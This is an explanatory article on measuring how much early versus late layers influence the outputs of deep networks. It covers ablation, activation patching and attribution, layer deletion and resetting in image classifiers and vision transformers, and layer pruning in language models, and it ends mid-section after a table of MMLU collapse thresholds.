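# How strongly early and late layers influence the outputs of deep networks

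## What it means for a layer to influence an output

A deep neural network computes its output in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, using weights fixed by training, and passes the result on. Image classifiers work this way, as do the language models behind today's chatbots, which have anywhere from about ten layers to a hundred or more. Whether the early or late layers do more to determine the output is an old question. Engineers who want a smaller and faster model want to know which layers they can remove. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, want to know which layers to study.

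"Early", "middle" and "late" describe a layer's position as a share of the network's total depth, so in a network of 32 layers, layer 3 is early and layer 30 is late. Published studies disagree about how strongly early and late layers influence the output, partly because they use the same words for different things. For example, two researchers who both report the "importance" of a layer may have measured quantities that rank the layers differently.

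### Layers, the residual stream and logits

In the simplest design each layer replaces its input with its output. Many deep networks instead have a residual design, in which a layer adds its result to what it received:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector (a list of numbers) that enters layer $l$, and $f_l(h_l)$ is what the layer computes from it. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last, layer $L$, gives a final state that is a plain sum:

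$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2) + \dots + f_L(h_L)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the architecture of most large language models, in these terms, calling the running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes a result, and adds it back. This added term, $f_l(h_l)$, is the layer's write. It is easy to confuse with the state $h_{l+1}$, which also contains the input and every earlier write. Removing the write of layer 30 disturbs only that layer's work, whereas overwriting the state at layer 30 also disturbs the work of the 29 layers before it.

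A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate residual stream for each. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model used in much of this research, each token's stream is a vector of 768 numbers (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). A transformer layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and each one before it, averages what it reads from their streams using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the token's own stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small neural network, then processes each token's stream separately.

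Because layers add their outputs to the stream, any component can directly affect any later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore represents a transformer as a graph with links between distant layers. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. They also expected the stream to be crowded, because the first half of a 50-layer model contains about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they saw hints that some components only clear space. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds more free space than this suggests, at least in a model with a 768-dimensional stream. That model's layers all work in roughly the same part of the stream and leave about 580 dimensions free. In a demonstration with two hand-made components, a head at layer 8 marks occurrences of the word "did", and a unit at layer 10 responds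 to the mark by promoting the word "good". This raises "good" from rank 920 among the candidates to rank 3 where the head fires, while it stays near rank 1,800 elsewhere.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream's final vector at each token by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the results. Training consists mostly of adjusting the weights so that the token that actually comes next in a text gets a high probability. Even a model with no layers could do some of this. Its input vector would go straight to the unembedding, and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it could at best reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The layers are needed for any prediction that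 depends on more context than the current token.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out what this means for the logits. With the sum from above, the logit of a candidate token $i$ is

$$\text{logit}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\bigl(h_1 + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_L)\bigr)\cdot u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the column of the unembedding that belongs to token $i$ (with some fixed scaling folded in) and $\sigma$ measures the overall size of the final vector. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the logit splits cleanly into one share per layer. It does not quite stay fixed when somebody removes a layer, since the final vector then has a different size, and so the split is exact for the network as it runs and approximate for the network after surgery.

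### Direct and total effect

Using the formula to compare each layer's share of the logit does not settle how much each layer influences the output. An invented network of three layers shows why. The input is a number $x$. Layer 1 writes $A = x$, layer 2 reads $A$ and writes $B = 3A$, and layer 3 writes $C = 2$ whatever the input. The output is $A + B + C$. With $x = 1$, the writes are 1, 3 and 2, and the output is 6.

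Those three numbers are the layers' direct contributions, of which layer 2's is the largest and layer 1's the smallest. Deleting the layers one at a time gives a different order, with layer 1 first and layer 3 last. Without layer 1, $A$ is 0 and so $B$ is too, which leaves only $C$, and the output falls from 6 to 2. The output is 3 without layer 2 and 4 without layer 3.

| | Write | Direct contribution | Output after deletion | Drop |
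|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | A = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | B = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | C = 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Layer 1 ranks last by direct contribution and first by the effect of deleting it. Both rankings are correct, because layer 1 adds little to the output directly but much of the output depends on it.

McGrath and colleagues take the terms for this difference from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when the component takes a new value and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component takes the new value and every other component keeps its original value. In the example, setting $A$ to 0 while holding $B$ at 3 gives an output of 5, a direct effect of 1. Leaving $A$ at 1 in the final sum while layer 2 receives a 0 gives an output of 3, and the drop of 3 is the indirect effect,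 the part that travels through later layers. For layer 3, which has nothing after it, the direct and total effects are the same.

The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect. If layer 2 wrote $-A$ instead of $3A$, deleting layer 1 would leave the output unchanged, even though layer 1 would still contribute 1 directly. In real language models, later layers can also change what they write in ways that offset a deletion, which researchers call self-repair.

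The drops in the table add up to 9, although the output was only 6, because the route from layer 1 through layer 2 contributes 3 and is counted both when layer 1 is deleted and when layer 2 is deleted. A drop after deletion is therefore not a share of the output. A statement like "the first ten layers account for 60% of the output" makes sense for direct contributions but not for a sum of separate deletions.

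The comparison also depends on which output the experimenter scores. Suppose the 6 in the example is the right answer's lead, in logits, over a single rival. The softmax turns that lead into a probability of 99.8%. Deleting layer 1, 2 or 3 cuts the lead to 2, 3 or 4, and the probability to about 88%, 95% or 98%. The losses are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 in logits, but roughly 7.5 to 3 to 1 in probability. If the experimenter only counts whether the right answer still wins, none of these deletions has any effect. Now suppose instead that layer 3 adds its 2 to the logits of all candidates. Deleting it would lower every logit by 2 but leave the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. McGrath and colleagues avoid counting such uniform shifts by subtracting the average logit before comparing.

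"Which layer matters more" therefore has no answer until somebody says what they change, what they change it to, and which output they score. Real studies have to settle more than that. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six choices in the design of such an experiment besides the score itself:

- the size of the pieces into which the experimenter divides the network;
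- whether to alter a piece or only one of its connections;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to destroy a working signal or restore a broken one;
- whether to alter the pieces under study or all the others.

They compared seven well-known studies on these points and found no two with the same method.

### Ablation, activation patching and attribution

Ablation measures a component's total effect by replacing its write with another value and recording how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the write with zeros. In a residual network, zeroing a layer's entire write is the same as skipping the layer, since adding nothing leaves $h_{l+1} = h_l$. In a network without residual connections, zeroing a layer's output would also discard what every earlier layer computed. Zeroing only the attention sublayer removes less than skipping the layer, because the layer's MLP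 sublayer still runs. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average write over many inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its write on another input drawn at random.

These ablations give different answers even in the three-layer example. Let the inputs be 1 and −1 equally often, so that the average write is 0 for layers 1 and 2 and 2 for layer 3. With $x = 1$, mean ablation of layers 1 and 2 changes the output by 4 and 3, as before, but mean ablation of layer 3 replaces 2 with 2 and changes nothing. Resampling from the input −1 changes the output by 8 for layer 1, 6 for layer 2 and 0 for layer 3. Miller and colleagues explain that, in general, mean and resample ablation delete whatever varies across the chosen inputs and leave whatever is constant. They are therefore useful for studying how a model picks out a particular name in a sentence, with the grammar taken for granted, but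 they do not show whether the model could do without the layer.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured how much the replacement value can distort a result. They argue that an ablation can harm a model by deleting the information the component carried, and that it may also insert misleading information, because later layers treat the replacement as a real result. They call this second effect spoofing. To keep it small, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage for each component. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something to a person whose name the model has to supply. For the median component, the best constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. The best constant gives the model no more information about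 the input than a zero does, so on their account the other 89% of the damage from zero ablation is spoofing.

Zero ablation also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one they got by replacing what each component writes with what it writes for a near-identical sentence containing other names. The correlation was only 0.59 for zero ablation, against about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation. They tested one small model on one task, and the components were single heads and MLP sublayers rather than whole layers. Still, the result is reason enough not to interpret a large drop under zero ablation as a large loss of information.

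Activation patching uses two inputs that call for different outputs, usually a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one that differs in a name or a number. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces an internal state or write with its value from the other, and measures how much the output changes. Resample ablation is nearly the same operation, and some researchers use the two names interchangeably, but the purpose differs. In patching, the experimenter chooses the second input deliberately, so the result concerns whatever distinguishes the pair. Replacing the whole state at every token, at any depth, makes the rest of the run identical to the other run, so the output always matches that run's. The method becomes informative when the experimenter patches the state at one token, or one component's write.

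The direction of a patch can affect the measured influence. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run, from denoising, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run. In the three-layer example, however, both change the output by the same amount. With $x = 1$ as clean and $x = 0$ as corrupted, putting $A = 0$ into the clean run lowers the output from 6 to 2, and putting $A = 1$ into the corrupted run raises it from 2 to 6.

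Now let layer 2 also multiply what it gets from layer 1 by the network's input, so that $B = 3Ax$. At $x = 1$ the output is unchanged, and noising layer 1 still lowers it by 4. Denoising layer 1 raises the output by only 1, because $x$ is 0 in the corrupted run and layer 2 therefore writes 0 whatever layer 1 supplies. The remaining 3 depends on layer 1 and the rest of the network together, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it an interaction effect. Of the two scores, only the noising score includes it.

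They prove that this can happen at every component, because the residual stream always lets information flow around whatever the experimenter patches. The effect vanishes when the later layers respond linearly and stays small when the two inputs are close. Their measurements on attention heads are consistent with this. The rank correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.996 on a task where the inputs differ in whether one word is singular or plural. On the name task with unrelated names, it was 0.51 for GPT-2 small and only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium.

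Scores for single components also don't predict the effect of replacing several at once. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of all 144 attention heads reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the task. Some of the other 118 heads evidently work against the right answer, or do so once the 26 are replaced. An estimate of what the early half of a network does should therefore come from intervening on that whole half at once, not from adding up the scores of its layers.

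Attribution runs the network normally and divides its output among the parts. The simplest version is the split of the logit given earlier, in which each layer gets the product of its write with the unembedding column of the scored token. This needs only one run, and the shares add up to the whole logit, but it measures only direct effect and leaves out anything that other layers do with a layer's result. Other versions use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in a write and so include effects that pass through later layers. As Li and Janson note, gradients are local, so in a strongly nonlinear network the response to a tiny change may be a poor guide to what would happen if the write were removed.

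### Which layers can reach which tokens

In a feedforward network, computation runs from the first layer to the last, so a layer can affect only the layers after it. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, layer 1 can affect 11 others and layer 12 can affect none. The number of routes to the output grows even faster with the number of layers that follow. The write of layer $s$ can pass through or around each of the $L - s$ layers after it, which gives $2^{L-s}$ routes, only one of them direct. Layer 1 of the invented network has four routes, of which the arithmetic uses two. Early layers therefore have far more opportunity for indirect influence, though any layer that reads an early write could also cancel it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network uses these indirect routes.

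Transformers have a further restriction, because influence can also pass from one token to later ones. The blogger nostalgebraist explains it in *information flow in transformers* by describing the model as a computer program. The program is a single function that runs once for each token and returns the next one. The token "a" alone is not enough to return "dog" after "Fido is a", so the runs share a memory. This memory has one numbered block per layer, and each block has a cell for every position in the text. The function can use a block only through a single instruction, which writes to the current token's cell and then reads that cell and the cells of all earlier tokens. It must use every block exactly once, in order.

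The first block therefore receives its data before the function has read anything. It holds something about "Fido", something about "is" and something about "a", each computed in ignorance of the rest. Later blocks hold the results of more work. Suppose the function reaches block 4 when it is 20% of the way through and block 16 when it is 80% of the way through. Block 16 can hold conclusions that take too much computation to be ready for block 4, but the run for the next token cannot get at them until it is itself 80% done, with little time left to build on them. Early parts of the function receive weak data and have plenty of time to process it, and late parts receive strong data and have hardly any. (In the usual terminology the contents of the blocks are the keys and values of the attention sublayers, and a model that is generating text stores them in what engineers call the KV cache.)

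The restriction exists because it lets a computer process all the tokens of a text at once during training, when the whole text is known in advance. The computer runs every copy of the function up to the first block, has all of them write to it and then read from it, and goes on to the second block. This works only because no copy depends on a result that another copy has yet to compute. If the first line of the run for "is" could read block 16 of the run for "Fido", the computer would have to finish "Fido" before it could begin "is", and so on through the text. When a model generates text one token at a time, every block already holds finished results for "Fido" by the time the model starts on "is", so the early layers could use them.

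Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before transformers, had that problem, and nostalgebraist credits parallel training with most or perhaps all of the transformer's advantage over them. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out that parallel training limits each layer to lower-level representations of the past, although higher-level ones exist.

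Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state the rule formally. The state at token $t$ after layer $l$ can draw on the earlier states

$$\{(t', l') : t' < t,\; l' < l\}$$

that is, on earlier tokens at shallower depths only. Read from the side of the writer, this means that what layer $s$ writes at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention sublayers of layers above $s$. In a 32-layer model, layer 1 has 31 such layers above it and layer 31 has one. Layer 32 has none, and what it writes at a token goes into the prediction at that token and nowhere else.

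The restriction can make models fail on questions that take more than one step. To answer "In which country was the author of this novel born?", a model must identify the author before it can find the country. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions of this type. The models sometimes failed because the intermediate answer emerged at a layer too deep for the remaining layers to complete the second step. Copying that late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

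The same effect accumulates over a long text. A record that the model has to update at each token moves to deeper layers as the text continues. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a model's depth therefore limits how well it can track anything that changes. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track a sequence of reshufflings of five objects. Even with eight times the standard training, the models were reliable only up to 6 reshufflings and performed at chance from 12 on.

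Late layers can influence early layers only through the tokens that the model emits. When a model generates text, its final layer helps choose the next token, which layer 1 then takes as input. This route carries little information, since Tirosh and colleagues calculate that the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits.

In many experiments on layers, the researcher supplies a fixed text, so the next input doesn't depend on the model's prediction and a change at the last layer can't affect any later token. The comparison between early and late layers therefore depends on the token positions at which a layer's write is removed. Removing it only at the final token, and scoring the prediction there, leaves intact everything an early layer has already sent forward from previous tokens. Removing it at all tokens takes that away too, but for the last layer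 the score is the same either way.

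## Deleting and resetting layers in image classifiers

Much of the early evidence on layer influence comes from image classifiers. A classifier takes in pixels and returns one logit for each class, such as "frog" or "truck". It makes one prediction per image, so there are no later tokens for a layer to affect. Most experiments measure the error rate, the share of test images on which a wrong class gets the highest logit, so deleting a layer does not change the result if it only shrinks the right class's lead.

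Three image datasets recur: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand classes). Most of the networks are convolutional, meaning their layers slide small filters across the image.

### Deleting one block at a time

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual (or skip) connections, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet). The ResNet's layers are grouped into 54 blocks, each of which serves as a single layer in the residual equation. They trained both convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, removed one layer or block at a time, and tested what was left without retraining.

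Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, except that removing one of the few downsampling blocks, which reduce the image's resolution, lowered accuracy modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, but deleting its downsampling blocks lowered accuracy somewhat more.

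Layer importance did not decline steadily from early to late in either network. Deleting any layer of the VGG network made the network fail, so the test could not rank its layers. In the residual network, whether a block changed the resolution mattered more than its depth.

### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting the paths from input to output. Take three blocks, and suppose that each one only multiplies its input by a number, $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$, before adding the result back. The output is then

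$$y_3 = (1+a_1)(1+a_2)(1+a_3)\,y_0$$

$$= (1 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_1a_2 + a_1a_3 + a_2a_3 + a_1a_2a_3)\,y_0$$

Each of the eight terms is one path, which goes through some blocks and skips the others. Deleting block 2 sets $a_2$ to zero and leaves four paths: $1$, $a_1$, $a_3$ and $a_1a_3$. In general, $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting any one block leaves $2^{n-1}$. A three-layer network without skip connections has only the path $a_1a_2a_3$, so deleting any layer breaks it.

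An early block has more routes to the output than a late block, but fewer routes lead into it. Block $s$ of $n$ has $2^{s-1}$ routes in and $2^{n-s}$ routes out, so $2^{n-1}$ paths pass through it whatever its position. Path counting therefore gives no reason to expect early blocks to matter more or less than late ones.

Viewing the network as a collection of paths shows only how the blocks are connected. Because the blocks are nonlinear, block 3 responds to the sum of everything it receives, and its output does not split into a separate piece for each path. Some paths also matter more than others. In the 54-block network, path lengths cluster around 27 blocks, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length and found that the gradient reaching the input, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, shrank roughly exponentially with path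 length. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total.

To check that the long paths weren't needed in training, they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch of images. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence about how the network learns, but it doesn't measure how much each path contributes to the trained network's output.

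Deleting several blocks does more harm. If $d$ of $n$ blocks go, the share of paths of length $x$ that survives is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \bigg/ \binom{n}{x}$$

With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, about 34% of the paths of length 5 survive, 1.5% of those of length 17, and 0.04% of those of length 27. Veit and colleagues found an error rate of around 20% at this point and a severe loss of performance after 20 deletions. They describe the first loss as slight, although the error rate had roughly tripled. Their stronger evidence for calling the network an ensemble, a collection of smaller networks that vote, is that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs of blocks.

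Two follow-up papers from the same year develop this idea. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaces depth with width. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version had an error rate of 7.37%. These results show that a shallow network can nearly match a deep one on this task, but not that the deep one works as a collection of shallow ones. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble changes during training, mostly through a scaling factor in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread.

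### Returning a layer to its initial weights

A network starts training with random weights. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved those initial weights, trained the network, and then put the initial weights back in one layer while leaving the others as trained. In a second test they gave the layer fresh random weights, drawn from the same distribution. They did not retrain after either change. They called a layer "critical" if the change did serious damage and "ambient" if it did almost none. (In the journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) replaced "ambient" with "robust".)

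Deleting a layer tests whether the network needs the layer's computation, while resetting it to its initial weights tests whether the network needs what the layer learned. A reset layer still transforms its input, exactly as it did at the start of training, when the layers around it began adjusting to it. Fresh random weights are no more random than the initial ones, but the other layers were never trained with them. The last layer of a residual network turns the final features into class scores, so deleting it would leave no scores. The network tolerates resetting this layer to its initial weights but not replacing them with fresh ones, presumably because the earlier layers learned to produce features that suit the initial weights.

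Which layers were critical depended on the architecture:

- In a fully connected network (one in which every unit reads every unit of the layer before) with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. The others tolerated their initial weights, but fresh random weights in any layer reduced the network to guessing.
- In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, more layers were critical. They were again the early ones, and the late layers tolerated a reset.
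- In residual networks, critical blocks occurred throughout the depth. These networks consist of stages that work at successively lower resolutions, and the first block of a stage, which has no plain skip connection, tended to be critical. The blocks that tolerated their initial weights also tolerated fresh ones, possibly because the skip connection carries most of the signal past them.

Wider fully connected networks tolerated resets better, though extra width helped less on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST. In small residual networks such as ResNet18, many blocks with plain skip connections became critical on ImageNet. A layer's position is therefore a poor predictor of how much resetting it matters, unless one also knows how much spare capacity the network has for its task.

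Zhang and colleagues considered whether the early layers were critical because training had changed them most. They measured how far each layer's weights had moved and, in the MNIST network, found no obvious correlation between that distance and how well the layer tolerated a reset.

They also trained residual networks in which every block except the first of each stage stayed frozen at its initial weights, and others without those blocks. The error rates, in per cent, compare with a reset of a single such block as follows:

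| | Intact | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen in training | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

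(The last column repeats because the three networks differ only in how many blocks each stage has, so they become the same network once those blocks are gone.)

Resetting one block of the 152-layer network lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point on either dataset. On ImageNet, the two deeper networks do better with frozen random blocks than without them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random transformations are useful there. The benefit doesn't extend to ResNet50, which does worse with the frozen blocks than without them on both datasets.

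In the deeper networks on CIFAR-10, resetting all the blocks that tolerated a reset individually ruined performance when done at once. Resetting every second block, about half the total, did much less harm.

### How a small change grows with depth

The critical early layers of the plain networks fit an earlier theoretical argument. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) studied how a curve of inputs, such as a circular arc from one image to another, changes as it passes through a network. Each layer maps the curve to a new one. If the curve gets longer, neighbouring inputs are moving apart, so a small change is growing.

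For a network with random weights and the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, they proved a lower bound on the expected length after $d$ layers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,l\bigl(z^{(d)}\bigr)\right] \;\ge\; O\!\left(\frac{\sigma_w\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+1}}\right)^{\!d} l(x)$$

Here $l(x)$ is the length of the input curve, $l(z^{(d)})$ is its length at layer $d$, $k$ is the number of units per layer, and the random weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/k$. In a wide layer the fraction is close to $\sigma_w$, so the growth depends mainly on the size of the weights. When the factor per layer exceeds 1, the curve lengthens exponentially with depth.

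By the same reasoning, a change that starts inside the network grows exponentially with the number of layers after it. If each layer of a ten-layer network multiplied the size of a change by 1.5, a change after layer 1 would pass through nine more layers and grow about 38-fold. A change after layer 9 would grow only 1.5-fold.

Raghu and colleagues tested this prediction by adding noise to the weights of one layer in a trained convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, noise of magnitude 0.25 cut accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by barely 2 when added to the fifth. In a related test on MNIST, they froze a network at its random weights except for one hidden layer, which they trained. The network performed better the earlier that layer was.

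The theorem assumes fully connected layers, random weights, no skip connections and an input curve that is not a straight line. A similar bound holds for the hard-tanh nonlinearity, which clips large values. Trained networks meet these assumptions to different degrees. Raghu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did not show exponential growth at its usual starting weights, but training enlarged the weights until it did. Batch normalisation reduced the growth.

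Residual networks depart further from the theorem. A skip connection passes a change on at its original size, and the block adds only its own response to it. If that response is small, each block multiplies the change by a factor near 1, so a change at an early block has not much more effect on the output than one at a late block. This fits the deletions by Veit and colleagues, in which the damage did not grow steadily towards the early blocks. Batch normalisation in their network could also have produced that result. But Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, and the critical blocks of their residual networks were still spread over the whole depth, so skip connections probably account for much of the difference.

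Exponential growth doesn't fully explain the plain networks either. It predicts that layers become gradually less sensitive with depth, but Zhang and colleagues found a sharp drop after the first layer of the MNIST network. A reset also changes the weights much more than a little noise does, and it returns them to values they had before.

### Removing neurons and channels

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of fully connected networks by how much each one's output reveals about the image's class. They then set more and more neurons to zero in order of rank. Removing one neuron at a time shows little in such networks, because others carry similar information.

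When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, in networks with ReLU, the more informative neurons were also the more important ones. The two results are compatible because neurons in later layers generally reveal more about the class, so ranking the whole network together puts many early neurons at the bottom. Each of these detects a general feature that reveals little about the class on its own but a good deal in combination with others. Amjad and colleagues conclude that researchers should not compare such scores across layers. For example, a late neuron that clearly indicates "frog" isn't necessarily more influential than an early one that indicates nothing recognisable.

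Morcos and colleagues found that cumulative ablation impaired networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, more than networks that generalised well. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two neurons together often did more harm than the combined harm from removing each alone. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on ImageNet, they also found that the most sensitive layers differed from class to class. An average over all classes can therefore hide a layer on which a few classes depend heavily.

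Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found a similar shift from general to specific in ResNet-50. For 50,000 ImageNet images, they used gradients to assign each channel (the output of one filter across the image) a positive or negative share of the highest logit. In deeper layers, fewer channels accounted for most of each decision. Early channels tended to make positive and negative contributions of similar size at different places in the image, while later channels' contributions were more one-sided.

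They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and removed those most closely tied to one class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. Such targeted removal became sharply more effective between blocks 6 and 7. But the channels' contributions at any depth add up to roughly the same output score, so they cannot be used to rank the layers by size of influence. The removal results show that late channels influence particular classes more selectively, not that they influence the output more.

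### Redundant layers in vision transformers

Vision transformers apply the transformer design to images by cutting each image into patches and treating each patch as a token. Unlike in the language models described earlier, each token can receive information from every other token at every layer, regardless of their order.

Melander and colleagues applied their method to ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, and scored its token states, attention sublayers and MLP sublayers. Contributions were again concentrated in fewer units than activations were. Removing the units their method selected had a weaker effect than in convolutional networks, but a stronger effect than removing units chosen by activation. They suspect the weaker effect is partly because their method treats tokens as if they were image positions in a convolutional network. The result is therefore only weak evidence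 that influence is more diffuse in ViT-B than in convolutional networks, and it doesn't show which layers matter most.

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed layers from several models and measured their accuracy on ImageNet without retraining. They removed the layers whose outputs were closest in direction to their inputs. Removing one layer from ViT-B lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points from 80.3%, and removing four left it at 3.3%. DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, withstood roughly twice as many removals before its accuracy collapsed. Training therefore affects how redundant the layers are, even when depth is fixed.

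DINOv2, a 40-layer model trained without labels before it received a classifier, kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after losing ten whole layers. It kept less after losing ten attention sublayers (83.7%) or ten MLP sublayers (89.5%), although each of these removals takes away less of the network. The two sublayers of a layer may partly offset each other, so that removing both disturbs the residual stream less than removing one. The tests also targeted different layers, because Viespoli and Nanni ranked whole layers and sublayers separately.

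Viespoli and Nanni recovered much of the lost accuracy by keeping the pruned models fixed and training only a new classifier on top. With half of its 80 sublayers removed, DINOv2 then retained a median of 98.0% of its accuracy across 12 other datasets. In many cases, the pruned models had evidently kept useful information that the original classifier could no longer use. DINOv3, a 24-layer model trained to imitate a much larger one, tolerated removals less well. Even with a new classifier, its median accuracy was below that of the intact model at every number of removals. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that compressing a large model into a small one leaves little that can be removed without losing accuracy, but they tested only one such model.

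Their experiments show how many layers a model can lose under one selection rule. Because the rule chooses the layers, the experiments don't compare early and late deletions of equal size. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for three related vision models in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*. They deleted every possible run of consecutive layers from the part of each model that combines several views of a scene, producing 3,018 versions in total. That part had 36 or 48 layers, depending on the model. The models output camera positions and three-dimensional structure, so the score was geometric error rather than the share of correct labels.

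Deleting a long run of early layers or a shorter run of late ones did little damage to any of the three models. Deletions that included the layers in between did more damage on both indoor and outdoor scenes. This differs from language models, in which researchers often find the middle-to-late layers easiest to remove, and from some vision transformers whose late layers change the representation very little. However, the "early" layers here receive each view only after an image encoder, itself a deep vision transformer, has processed it. The experiment left that encoder intact.

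## Deleting layers from language models

Experiments that delete layers from language models have produced two results that seem to conflict. In 2024, one group removed up to half the layers of some models, mostly from the later part, and the models answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, which suggests that late layers hardly matter. In 2026, another group removed one layer at a time from two large models and found that, apart from the first few layers, removing a later layer did more damage than removing an earlier one. The experiments differ in how many layers the researchers removed at once, whether they retrained the model afterwards, and how they scored it.

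### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven open models: three from the Llama-2 family (32, 40 and 80 layers), two from the Qwen family (32 and 40), and Mistral 7B and Phi-2 (32 each). They expected late layers to be easier to remove for two reasons. First, deleting a layer changes the input to every layer after it, so an early deletion disturbs more of the network. Second, they expected the residual stream to change slowly after the first layers, so a late layer would receive nearly the same input whether or not the layer before it had been removed.

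To remove $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the states entering and leaving each block of $n$ consecutive layers, at the last token of a text. They averaged this angle over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side. In an optional final step, which they call healing, they briefly retrained the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. They kept the existing weights fixed, stored at low precision, and trained only small matrices added to the MLP sublayers.

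The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, and then fell abruptly to chance. The threshold depended on the model:

| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

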